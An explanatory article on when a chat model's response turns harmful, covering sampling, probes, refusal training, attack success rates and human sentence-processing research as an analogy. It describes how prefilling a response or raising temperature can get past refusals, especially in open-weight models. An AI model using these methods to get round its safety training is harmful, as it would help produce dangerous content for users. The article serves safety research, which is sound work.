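# When a language model's response becomes harmful, and when it can still be turned back

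## How a chat model writes a response and refuses a request

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It writes its answer in order, one small piece of text at a time. Its developers train it to refuse requests for help with something seriously harmful, but the training sometimes fails and the model gives a harmful answer. Because the model writes piece by piece, researchers can ask at what point the answer became harmful, whether it could still have turned out harmless at that point, and what would have made it do so.

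Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the example of a user who asks for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, replies that it cannot fulfil the request and explains why at some length. A compliant answer would begin by agreeing, then discuss locks, windows and tools. The two answers differ from the first word, but they may not diverge permanently until later. The compliant answer might note after a sentence that burglary is a crime and decline, or the refusal might move on to general remarks about how burglars work and end up supplying what the user wanted.

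Four things about a model's response are easy to confuse. First, someone who reads only the request may predict the outcome correctly most of the time, even though the model could go either way on a single try. Second, measurements inside the model may show that the text it is writing is harmful, but not whether more harm must follow. Third, the outcome may be settled, meaning that the model, left alone, would end the same way nearly every time. Fourth, a settled outcome may still change if someone intervenes, for instance by inserting a sentence into the response.

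### Tokens and sampling

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model turns all the text so far into a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this distribution as conditional on the request and on the response tokens already in place:

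P(next token | prompt, prefix)

The prompt is everything that comes before the response, and the prefix is the part of the response already written. The depth is the number of tokens in the prefix. At depth 0 the prefix is empty, so the next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt.

A separate and much simpler procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five. In an example from a University of Washington lecture, greedy decoding continues a sentence about Paris with the fact that it is the capital of France, while unrestricted sampling can produce a string of unrelated words. A common compromise is to sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up a fixed share of the probability, such as 90%.

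Most systems also have a setting called temperature, T. The model first gives each token w a score s(w), and the probabilities follow from the scores:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a lower temperature sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. According to *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), sharply peaked distributions produce repetitive text and flat ones produce incoherent text.

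Temperature also affects how likely a model is to refuse. Suppose the first token after the burglary request can only be one that begins a refusal, with probability 0.99, or one that begins an agreement, with probability 0.01. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the agreeing token comes up about 9% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so the agreeing token comes up about once in ten thousand draws.

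The token the procedure picks is added to the prefix, and the model runs again on the longer text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, which means only that each prediction depends on what came before it in the sequence (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier ones. Once a token is in the prefix, the model processes it the same way whether it had a 1% chance of being picked or was the most likely choice.

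In the two-token example, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore 0.99 times the chance of harm after the refusing token, plus 0.01 times the chance of harm after the agreeing token. That last chance could be close to 1 or close to 0, and it can't be inferred from how rare the agreeing token is. Anyone who can run the model can estimate it by holding the prefix fixed and sampling the rest of the response many times. Repeating this with longer prefixes locates the commitment point, the earliest position after which fresh sampling almost never changes whether the response is harmful.

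### The chat format

The network underneath a chat model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software has to flatten the conversation into that form, following rules called the chat template. Each message gets a role: system for standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, user for the person typing, and assistant for the model's replies.

Special tokens mark where each message starts and stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than linguistic content. These tokens differ between model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists separate sets for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and notes that Gemma's template has no system role.

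After the user's message, the template adds the assistant header, which is the set of tokens that opens an assistant turn. In Lambert's example, a system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat. The flattened sequence stops right after the header, so the most likely continuation is whatever an assistant would write there. The model then generates tokens until it produces the special token that ends the turn. The header is the last thing the model processes before the first word of its answer, which makes it a natural place to look for signs of what that answer will be.

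### Hidden states and probes

To look there, researchers need something to read. Between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities lies a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model computes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for every token position. This vector is the hidden state. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual notation, in which h_ℓ stands for the state at layer ℓ. At the last layer, L, one matrix multiplication turns the state at the newest position into the token scores:

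scores = W·h_L + b

These are the scores s(w) in the temperature formula. In a model that works strictly from left to right, the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. So a hidden state at the assistant header can carry information about the request, and perhaps about the likely answer, but not about which tokens sampling will draw.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a hidden state. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher collects texts with labels, "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the model, saves the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and fits a formula that predicts the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form of a linear probe:

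ŷ = g(W·h + b)

The weights W and the offset b come from fitting, and g converts the result into a prediction, such as a probability of harm. If the probe predicts well on texts not used in fitting, the hidden state contains the information in an accessible form.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. For example, if most harmful texts in the probe's training set concern crime and most harmless ones concern cooking, the probe may learn to detect crime, and then flag a refusal to discuss burglary as well as instructions for it. A better choice of texts helps with that confusion, but to find out whether a property drives the output, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the next token changes.

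### How training teaches refusal

A model acquires its behaviour in stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

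The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token prediction objective on requests and good responses in the chat format. Developers usually leave the request tokens out of the objective so that the model learns to produce only the responses. To teach refusal at this stage, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. The burglary request would be followed by a refusal, and training would raise the probability of each token in that refusal.

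Preference training works on whole responses. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers commonly fit a reward model to these choices. It assigns each response a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second is

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chat model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization, a later method, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. If the judges consistently choose refusals over instructions for burglary, either method makes refusal more likely.

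Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual procedure does little to teach a model to turn back partway through a harmful response. People who write fine-tuning examples seldom write a response that begins to help with a crime and then refuses, because nobody naturally writes that way. Reinforcement learning applies rewards to responses the model itself generated, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely reaches the text that would follow a harmful opening. This reasoning underlies the idea of shallow alignment, which is safety training that changes behaviour mainly over the first few response tokens.

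### Prefill

The model continues whatever text comes before, so a user or developer can write the start of its response. This text, called a prefill, goes right after the assistant header. Struppek and colleagues write the distribution of the next token as P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ), where x is the request and ŷ₁…ŷₖ are the k prefilled tokens. The model generates token k + 1 and the rest of the response as usual.

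Prefill is ordinarily used for harmless purposes. Groq, a company that runs models for other developers, recommends it for skipping introductory remarks and for keeping a response in a format such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. If the response already begins with an opening brace, the model will most likely continue with data. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for older models, Anthropic says that prefill can also help a character stay consistent in role-play. Researchers use prefill too. The tests in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) start the response to mathematics problems with a tag that calls for reasoning.

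Anthropic has since stopped letting developers prefill the final assistant turn. According to its *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error when a request ends in a partly written response, and developers should instead ask for the format they want or use a feature that enforces it. The guide lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as one former use of prefill. Prefill can also get around necessary refusals. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block prefill, but nobody can do so for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, because whoever runs the model controls every token in the sequence.

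### Attack success rate and its judges

Researchers who try to elicit harmful responses usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a judge counts the model's response as harmful. Qi and colleagues use this term only for tests with an attack, and call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate.

The figure depends heavily on how many tries each test case gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a comparison in which one method had one try per request and the other had 392. If a request yields a harmful response on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A rate from many tries therefore measures something different from a single-try rate, and only the single-try rate is very informative about what a typical response would have been.

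Human judgment is the usual standard for deciding which responses are harmful, but it is expensive. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated responses from 1, an outright refusal with an explanation, to 5, full compliance, and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. A 3 meant partial compliance, with serious caveats or gaps in the help. The raters judged compliance rather than real danger, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

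Keyword matching is the method that takes the least computation. A program checks whether the response begins with a stock phrase of refusal and counts everything else as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the dangers of detergent, but the program scored the response as a successful attack because it lacked a stock phrase. A worse defect for research on when a response shifts between refusal and compliance is that the method checks only the opening. It scores a response that starts to comply and then refuses as harmful, and one that apologises and then gives the instructions as safe.

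Most current work therefore uses a second language model to judge the response. This judge reads the whole text, but it can mistake a shared topic for compliance. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's devices and replied with advice for victims of a compromised wallet. The judge marked the attack as successful. The reported success rate of another attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model judged it, even with the same instructions. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of attacks spread over several messages, compares two judges with human ratings. It finds that Llama Guard, a model built for such judging, marks many harmless answers as unsafe. The general-purpose GPT judge raised fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall.

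*A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that model judges are, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance on responses to attacks. The human raters saw only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample largely lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to hard cases, and attacks produce many of them.

A judge's errors would matter less if they fell evenly on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate a study should expect to report:

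expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each give harmful responses half the time. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the second looks safer even though they are equally harmful.

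When an attacker prefills part of a response, a judge that reads the whole text may rate it harmful because of words the model did not write. Struppek and colleagues therefore show their judges only the request and the text the model generated. They use two judges, and in their main results they count an attack as successful only when both rate the response sufficiently harmful.

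## How people commit to an interpretation and revise it

People also take in language piece by piece, and they often settle on an interpretation before they have all the words. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how early this happens, how hard it is to revise the interpretation, and what remains of the original afterwards. Their findings suggest what to look for when a language model's response turns harmful, and researchers can run some of the same experiments directly on language models.

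### Interpretation word by word

In the 1970s William Marslen-Wilson asked people to repeat recorded speech aloud as they listened. The fastest lagged by about a quarter of a second, little more than a syllable. Even their mistakes usually fitted the grammar and meaning of the passage so far. This suggests that listeners start working out what a clause means before it ends.

Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues (1995) tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". When the table held one apple, which was on a towel, and a second, empty towel, people often glanced at the empty towel because they took "on the towel" to be the destination. When there were two apples and only one was on a towel, people rarely looked at the empty towel, because they needed the phrase to tell which apple the speaker meant. Listeners were using what they could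 see to interpret the sentence while they were still hearing it.

### Garden-path sentences and surprisal

Committing to an interpretation early saves time, but the interpretation is sometimes wrong. In a garden-path sentence, the opening suggests a reading that later words rule out. The standard example in this research is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate. So "hunted" has no object, and the sentence leaves open what the man was hunting. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the misreading.

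Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner (1982) recorded eye movements on sentences like this one. Readers slowed down where the text contradicted their first reading and often looked back at earlier words.

Many researchers now describe such slowdowns in terms of surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

The unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another.

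Some invented probabilities show how this works for the deer. Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer" a reader gives probability 0.9 to the object reading, in which the man hunted the deer, and 0.1 to the subject reading, in which the deer starts a new clause. Under the object reading "ran" cannot come next. Under the subject reading it has a probability of 0.02. Then

P(ran) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

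which gives a surprisal of 9.0 bits. With the comma, the reader would have been sure of the subject reading from the start, and "ran" would have had a probability of 0.02 and a surprisal of 5.6 bits. The garden path therefore costs 3.3 bits, which is −log₂ 0.1, the surprisal of the reading that turned out to be right.

Roger Levy (2008) explained why this quantity might track mental effort. Think of the reader as holding a probability for every complete structure the sentence might turn out to have, including all its remaining words. A new word eliminates the structures that do not contain it at that point. The survivors keep their relative sizes and grow to fill the gap, so each one's probability is divided by P(word). The standard measure of how far a set of beliefs has moved, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of new over old probability:

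Σ P(s | context, word) · log₂ [P(s | context, word) / P(s | context)] = −log₂ P(word | context)

The ratio in the brackets is 1/P(word) for every surviving structure s, so the average is the surprisal. On Levy's account, a word's surprisal is therefore the size of the belief update it causes. In the example, 3.3 of the 9 bits come from switching readings and the other 5.6 from learning which of many possible verbs came next.

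Commitment here is a matter of degree. A reader who had given the subject reading a probability of only 0.01 would have had another 3.3 bits of surprisal. A reader who had ruled it out entirely would have infinite surprisal and would need a way to recover the discarded reading, which the theory doesn't include.

Researchers use the next-word probabilities of language models to estimate surprisal, and the estimates are higher in ambiguous sentences at the words where people slow down. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) cites a result for GPT-2, a model from 2019, in which surprisal at the revealing words was about 4 bits higher in ambiguous sentences than in unambiguous ones. That difference is too small to explain how much people slow down, and the paper concludes that the same is true for every model it tested.

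Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, measured the gap with a task called Maze, in which people build a sentence by choosing which of two words fits at each position. Garden-path sentences slowed the 167 participants by about 450 milliseconds at the word that revealed the misreading, while predictions from 16 language models put the delay at about 155 milliseconds. For ordinary words, the same predictions were off by only 4 milliseconds on average. People may keep fewer readings open than the models do, or repairing a reading may take work beyond noticing that a word is improbable. In either case, a model's surprisal is a poor guide to how hard it is for a person to revise an interpretation.

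### Whether a wrong reading gets harder to undo

Ferreira and Henderson (1991) tested whether a mistaken reading becomes more entrenched the longer a reader holds it by having people judge whether sentences were grammatical. People accepted "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time. When "the town" was lengthened to "the town that the city bordered", acceptance fell to 18%. Longer sentences are harder in general, but the same addition lowered acceptance only from 82% to 64% in control sentences that did not invite the misreading. Phrases added after the noun lowered acceptance far more than adjectives added before it, which had little effect, so Ferreira and Henderson attributed the drop to the distance between the misread noun and the word that exposes the mistake.

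Tabor and Hutchins (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, named this a digging-in effect and tested it in three experiments. They compared "As the author wrote the book grew" with "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew", and included controls such as "As the author wrote the essay the book grew", where "wrote" already has its object. In the first experiment, 20 students judged 36 such items, and the added phrase reduced acceptance of the garden-path sentences more than of the controls. In the second, 48 students read the sentences one word at a time, pressing a key for each, and the added phrase slowed their reading of the last word more in the garden-path sentences than in the controls. They also answered 83% of questions correctly after the long garden-path sentences, compared with 88% or 89% in the other three conditions. In the third, 27 students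 read sentences that led them to make either one or two wrong attachments between words, and they took longer to undo two than one.

Tabor and Hutchins explain all three results with a computer model in which words form links, and each link gains strength in proportion to the strength it already has. According to *It's Harder to Break a Relationship When you Commit Long*, "describing Babylon" fits the mistaken reading, so processing it reinforces the mistake. The model also contains random noise. A longer ambiguous stretch gives the noise more time to push the wrong link past what Tabor and Hutchins call "the point of no return", after which the model can't reach the correct reading.

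Surprisal theory predicts something different, because on that theory the passing of time has no effect by itself. Each extra word shifts the odds between the two readings only if it is more likely under one of them. In the deer example, the odds are 9 to 1 for the object reading. A phrase such as "in the clearing" doesn't change them if it is equally likely under both readings. If it is twice as likely under the subject reading, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the surprisal caused by the garden path drops from 3.3 to 2.5 bits. If it is twice as likely under the object reading, the surprisal rises to 4.2 bits.

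Maina-Kilaas and Levy tested the two accounts against each other and found no evidence for digging in. They suspected that Tabor and Hutchins's result came from always putting the revealing word last, where readers also pause to take stock of the whole sentence. In the Maze task, and again when 225 people read word by word, garden-path sentences that ended on the revealing word showed a trend towards digging in. Sentences that continued past it showed a slight trend the other way, and so did the language models' predictions. None of the human trends was statistically reliable, and the study covered only one kind of garden path.

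So the reader's immediate difficulty at the word that reveals the mistake probably doesn't grow much with how long they have held the wrong interpretation. Judgments made after the sentence ends are more direct evidence of whether the reader ever reaches the right interpretation, and the effect of length is most consistent in those judgments.

### Misreadings that outlast the correction

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, found evidence that readers can repair a garden-path sentence only partly, contrary to the assumption that they either repair it completely or fail to understand it. They had people read 24 of these sentences and asked two kinds of questions. Nearly 90% correctly answered yes to "Did the deer run through the woods?", but about 60% also answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" Most people had evidently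 found the right subject for "ran" while keeping the deer as the object of "hunted", although no single structure allows both.

In one of the experiments, adding a comma raised the rate at which people correctly rejected the misreading from 35% to 73%. Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often stop at an interpretation that is "good enough" and don't check it against every word. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) later traced the misreading to competition between the two structures, with the first still active after the reader has built the second.

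However, a person could answer yes without misreading the sentence, simply from knowing that men who hunt near deer are usually hunting deer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, addressed this objection with a larger experiment. They showed each participant one sentence and one question, and collected ten answers for each of 456 combinations. In some sentences they replaced the deer with a child, which a man is unlikely to be hunting. In others they reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which removes the garden path without changing the meaning.

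People answered 95% of the simple questions correctly but only 37% of the questions about the misreading. Plausibility mattered more than word order. For sentences like the original one about the deer, reversing the clauses helped only slightly, and the difference just missed statistical significance. In the best-known example, therefore, much of what looks like a lingering misreading is probably a reasonable guess.

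The guess cannot explain everything. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy is washing himself, so it is wrong to say he washed the dog. Reversing the clauses here made a large and highly significant difference, which is the better evidence that people can keep a first reading even after correcting it.

### Reactions to objectionable statements

The sentences so far were chosen to be neutral. People object to harmful text, and they can start objecting before the sentence ends. Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of Dutch men while they filled in an attitude survey that appeared one word at a time. Twenty-one of the men belonged to a strict Christian party, and 22 were nonreligious and voted for parties with opposing views. A typical statement began "I think euthanasia is an acceptable" or "an unacceptable",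 so one word determined which group would object.

The response to an objectionable word differed from the response to an agreeable one within 200 to 250 milliseconds. A second difference, at around 400 milliseconds, was of a kind that researchers associate with difficulty fitting a word into its context, and a third came at 500 to 650 milliseconds. All three were small, about half a microvolt, and the two groups showed them for opposite statements. The differences disappeared when the evaluative word came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", because readers reached that word before they knew what was being evaluated. The main analysis used only statements with which people strongly agreed or disagreed. Including milder opinions shrank the effects by about a third, so the reaction, like the interpretation of a sentence, is a matter of degree.

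The earliest of the three effects may depend on the task. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 33 English speakers read short texts for understanding, without rating them. Every version of a text ended in the same sentence. In one text, a driver always sped up, but readers had first learned that children were crossing the road, that the car had no petrol, or that the driver was late. Speeding towards the children produced no detectable difference in brain responses at 150 to 250 milliseconds, but it did from about 300 milliseconds. Van Berkum's participants were judging every statement, which may have prepared them to react sooner.

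Meng and colleagues also used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to measure how predictable the critical words were. Average surprisal, which is higher for less predictable words, was 6.3 bits in the neutral texts, 8.1 in the immoral ones and 12.0 in the implausible ones. The immoral words drew the earlier response even though they were easier to predict than the implausible ones. Immorality ratings also helped explain the size of the late response after controlling for plausibility, but plausibility explained nothing more after controlling for immorality. The sample was small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that people register wrongdoing separately from improbability. If the same holds for language models, measuring how unexpected a harmful continuation is will not show whether the model represents it as harmful.

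### Stopping oneself in speech

These readers only had to react, whereas a speaker who notices something wrong has to stop talking. A speaker is also more like a chat model, since both produce the words themselves.

Willem Levelt (1983) analysed 959 corrections that Dutch speakers made while describing networks of coloured dots. In an ordinary correction, such as "then left to, uh, right to the blue dot", the speaker breaks off, often fills the gap with a word like "uh" or "no", and then resumes with the corrected words. Levelt argued that speakers break off as soon as they detect the trouble, even in the middle of a word. When several words pass before the interruption, the speaker probably noticed late. Speakers corrected fewer than half of the colours they got wrong.

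The listener hears the error, "left", before the correction, and has to work out which part of the sentence to replace. Levelt found that this is usually easy, because speakers make the correction fit grammatically with the words before the break.

Levelt interpreted some hesitations, in which a speaker pauses or says "uh" without having made an audible mistake, as signs that the speaker had caught an error before saying it. Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Bernard Baars (1982) tested this idea with obscene slips of the tongue. Participants silently read several pairs of words that began with the same two sounds in the same order, then had to say aloud a pair with those sounds in the opposite order. Reading the earlier pairs makes people more likely to swap the first sounds of the two words. The swap produced a harmless phrase for some pairs and an obscene one for others.

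People made fewer obscene slips than harmless ones. When a word pair could have led to an obscene slip, their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, rose even if they said the pair correctly. Motley and colleagues concluded that people had formed the obscene phrase in their minds and blocked it before speaking. The rise in arousal doesn't prove this, since a partly activated obscene word might also cause it, but together the two findings are good evidence for some check between planning a phrase and saying it.

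Speakers can correct themselves before speaking, which leaves no trace for the listener, or afterward, which leaves the original words in place. A chat model's refusal from the first word resembles the first kind of correction, and a refusal halfway through a harmful answer resembles the second.

### Garden-path sentences and language models

Several groups have given garden-path sentences to language models. In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested four models released between 2019 and 2023 (GPT-2, RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and Llama-2) on the 24 sentences from the experiment by Christianson and colleagues. They split each sentence into five pieces and, after each piece, compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" as answers to a question such as whether the man hunted the deer.

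Three of the four models favoured "yes" during the ambiguous part of the sentence, as people do. None switched to "no" when the second verb appeared. Adding the comma improved the final answers of GPT-2, Flan-T5 and Llama-2, but only Llama-2 switched to the correct interpretation as the sentence went on.

Li and colleagues also trained a probe to read sentence structure from the hidden states of two of the models. By the end of the sentence, the probe recovered the correct structure for 46% of the sentences without a comma from RoBERTa and 17% from GPT-2. But RoBERTa's answers still favoured the misreading. So a model can contain a corrected structure, at least in a form a probe can read, and still answer as if it had made no correction.

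Amouyal and colleagues gave many more models, mostly from 2024, the same questions that people had answered. The models did better than people. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 78% of the misreading questions correctly and Google's Gemma-2-27B 74%, compared with 37% for people. But like people, the models did worse when the garden path was present and when the noun was a plausible object, and word order mattered most for verbs like "washed". For most models, the six sentence types ranked in difficulty much as they did for people. Within each type, the larger models also matched people more closely on which sentences were hard.

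The errors also appeared in other tasks. When asked to split a garden-path sentence into two simple ones, models often made the deer the object of "hunted". With the clauses reversed, nearly all of the models were right more than 90% of the time. The image generator DALL-E 3 made the same kind of error when it drew a boy washing a dog. A model's probability of answering a question correctly also predicted, though not strongly, whether it would paraphrase the same sentence correctly. When one correctly paraphrased sentence and one incorrectly paraphrased sentence were chosen at random, the correctly paraphrased one had the higher probability about 70% of the time.

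Amouyal and colleagues find it surprising that models make these errors, since a model has the whole sentence available when it answers. This may be partly because most of these models process text from left to right. Their hidden states for "the deer" can't reflect the later "ran", so any correction has to happen in the states for later words. The original reading could therefore remain available when the model is asked about it, although nobody has shown that this causes the errors.

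In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared disruption at the word that reveals the misreading in left-to-right models and in masked models, such as BERT, which see the words on both sides of a position. They used 100 garden-path sentences, each with a closely matched control. For sentences like the one about the deer, that word was harder to predict than in the control by an average of 6.2 in the left-to-right models and 2.5 in the masked ones. These figures come from different scoring methods, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that can already see how the sentence ends would be expected to show less disruption in the middle.

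In the left-to-right models, the disruption continued into the following words. Outside the input layer, the hidden states for garden-path and control sentences differed most in the middle or later layers of those models, and in very early layers of the masked models. Only two left-to-right models passed the study's checks for scoring errors, both of them versions of GPT-2, and there were no human participants. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether current models recover the way people do.

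Across these experiments, much the same sentences are difficult for models and people. But people slow down far more than model surprisal predicts, and they get more of the questions wrong.

### Predictions for harmful responses

If a model enters a harmful response in the way a reader enters a garden path, the commitment should come early but in degrees. Suppose that 5% of responses to some request end up harmful, and that a particular opening appears in 60% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. After that opening, the chance of harm is

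0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

The opening has raised the chance of harm from 1 in 20 to about 3 in 4, but about a quarter of the responses that begin this way still end harmlessly. If the comparison with human reading holds, generating many continuations from each point in the response should show the chance of harm changing in steps of very different sizes, with a few tokens accounting for most of the change. If the chance instead jumped from near 0 to near 1 at a single token, the comparison would be misleading.

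The second prediction is that turning back becomes harder as the harmful text grows. The human evidence is divided over why. In Tabor and Hutchins's account, any extension of a mistaken interpretation strengthens it, while in the surprisal account only further evidence for the interpretation does. An experiment could test these accounts by extending a short harmful opening with either more harmful detail or the same number of neutral tokens. Both extensions should make a return to safety rarer if length alone entrenches the response, but only the harmful detail should if the effect depends on evidence. The neutral text might even make a return more likely, as some added phrases help readers recover from garden-path sentences.

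Such an experiment should record both how often the whole response ends safely and the chance of turning back at the next token, because the human results suggest that one can be high when the other is low. Sampling also adds something like the noise in Tabor and Hutchins's model, since each random draw can move the response toward or away from harm.

Third, a response that turns back should still show traces of the harmful answer it started to give. The most obvious trace is any harmful detail the model supplied before it refused. Less obvious traces might include later sentences that presuppose the abandoned answer, or a higher chance that the model continues that answer if the user asks again. Checking only whether the last paragraph is a refusal would miss these traces, so researchers would have to compare responses that turned back with responses that refused from the start, including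 how the model handles follow-up questions after each.

The analogy with harmful responses is imperfect because a garden-path sentence contains a word that proves the first reading wrong, and that word comes from someone else. A harmful response need not contain anything similar. Instructions for a burglary can continue grammatically and coherently to the end, and next-token prediction tends to continue in the direction the text has already taken. Any reason to turn back has to come from the model's own training or from someone who intervenes.

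A reader can also discard an interpretation without changing the text. But a harmful sentence in a model's response stays there and affects what follows, unless developers have trained the model to backtrack and drop it. Speakers are in a similar position once they have spoken, but they seem able to put a phrase together and reject it before anyone hears it. A model that answers without a separate reasoning stage has much less opportunity to do this, because each token it samples goes straight into the response.

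## Measuring when a response is settled

A claim that a model has "decided" to give a harmful answer could mean that the outcome is predictable, readable in the hidden states, settled, or irreversible even when someone intervenes. Each needs its own measurement, because any one can be true without the others.

### Four meanings of "decided"

An outcome is predictable if someone who sees the request, or the text so far, can usually say how the response will end, even if it could still end differently. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2. On average, about 92% of the samples were still refusals, so always predicting a refusal would usually have been correct. Yet, depending on the model, between 15% and 38% of these requests got at least one coherent answer in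 ten tries.

An outcome is readable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The classifier in *ForeSight* (2026) uses the states after the first response token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. The accuracy of any such classifier is limited because the outcome also depends on tokens that haven't been sampled yet. If 60% of the continuations after the first token are harmful, no probe can be right about more than 60% of them.

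Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, gave Llama-3.2 3B ten multiple-choice mathematics problems and estimated, at each token of its reasoning, how likely it was to end on each answer. A linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted these probabilities with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always assigning all the probability to the most common answer. A probe on the hidden states of a different model given the same text had an error of 0.19. The gap suggests that Llama's hidden states carry information about what it will generate next that the text alone does not, though the other model was smaller and may have extracted less information from the text.

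Greedy decoding is an extreme case because the request determines the whole response. The outcome is therefore settled before the first token, even if no observer or probe can predict it without running the model.

Whether an outcome is irreversible depends on the intervention. Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama's answers by adding a vector to its hidden states. In a problem about buying and selling a book, the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and most of the probability moved to a wrong answer, a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly often before that token and almost never after it. But anyone able to edit the text could still have replaced "loss" with "profit". Conversely, a badly chosen vector would fail at every token, even where the model could easily have given either answer.

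### The resampling curve

To measure whether an outcome is settled, take a response with tokens y₁…y_T and define

h_t = P(harmful outcome | prompt, y₁…y_t)

The resampling test estimates h_t by generating repeated continuations of the same prefix. Plotting these estimates against t gives the resampling curve. The curve starts at h₀, the share of responses to the request that are harmful, and ends at 0 or 1, because by then the response is complete. The commitment point is the earliest t from which the curve stays within a small tolerance, such as 0.01, of its final value.

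The starting value alone can distinguish models that look equally safe. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that refused all 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. They built a tree of each model's most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. These totals are lower bounds for the length of text examined, because the method discards improbable tokens.

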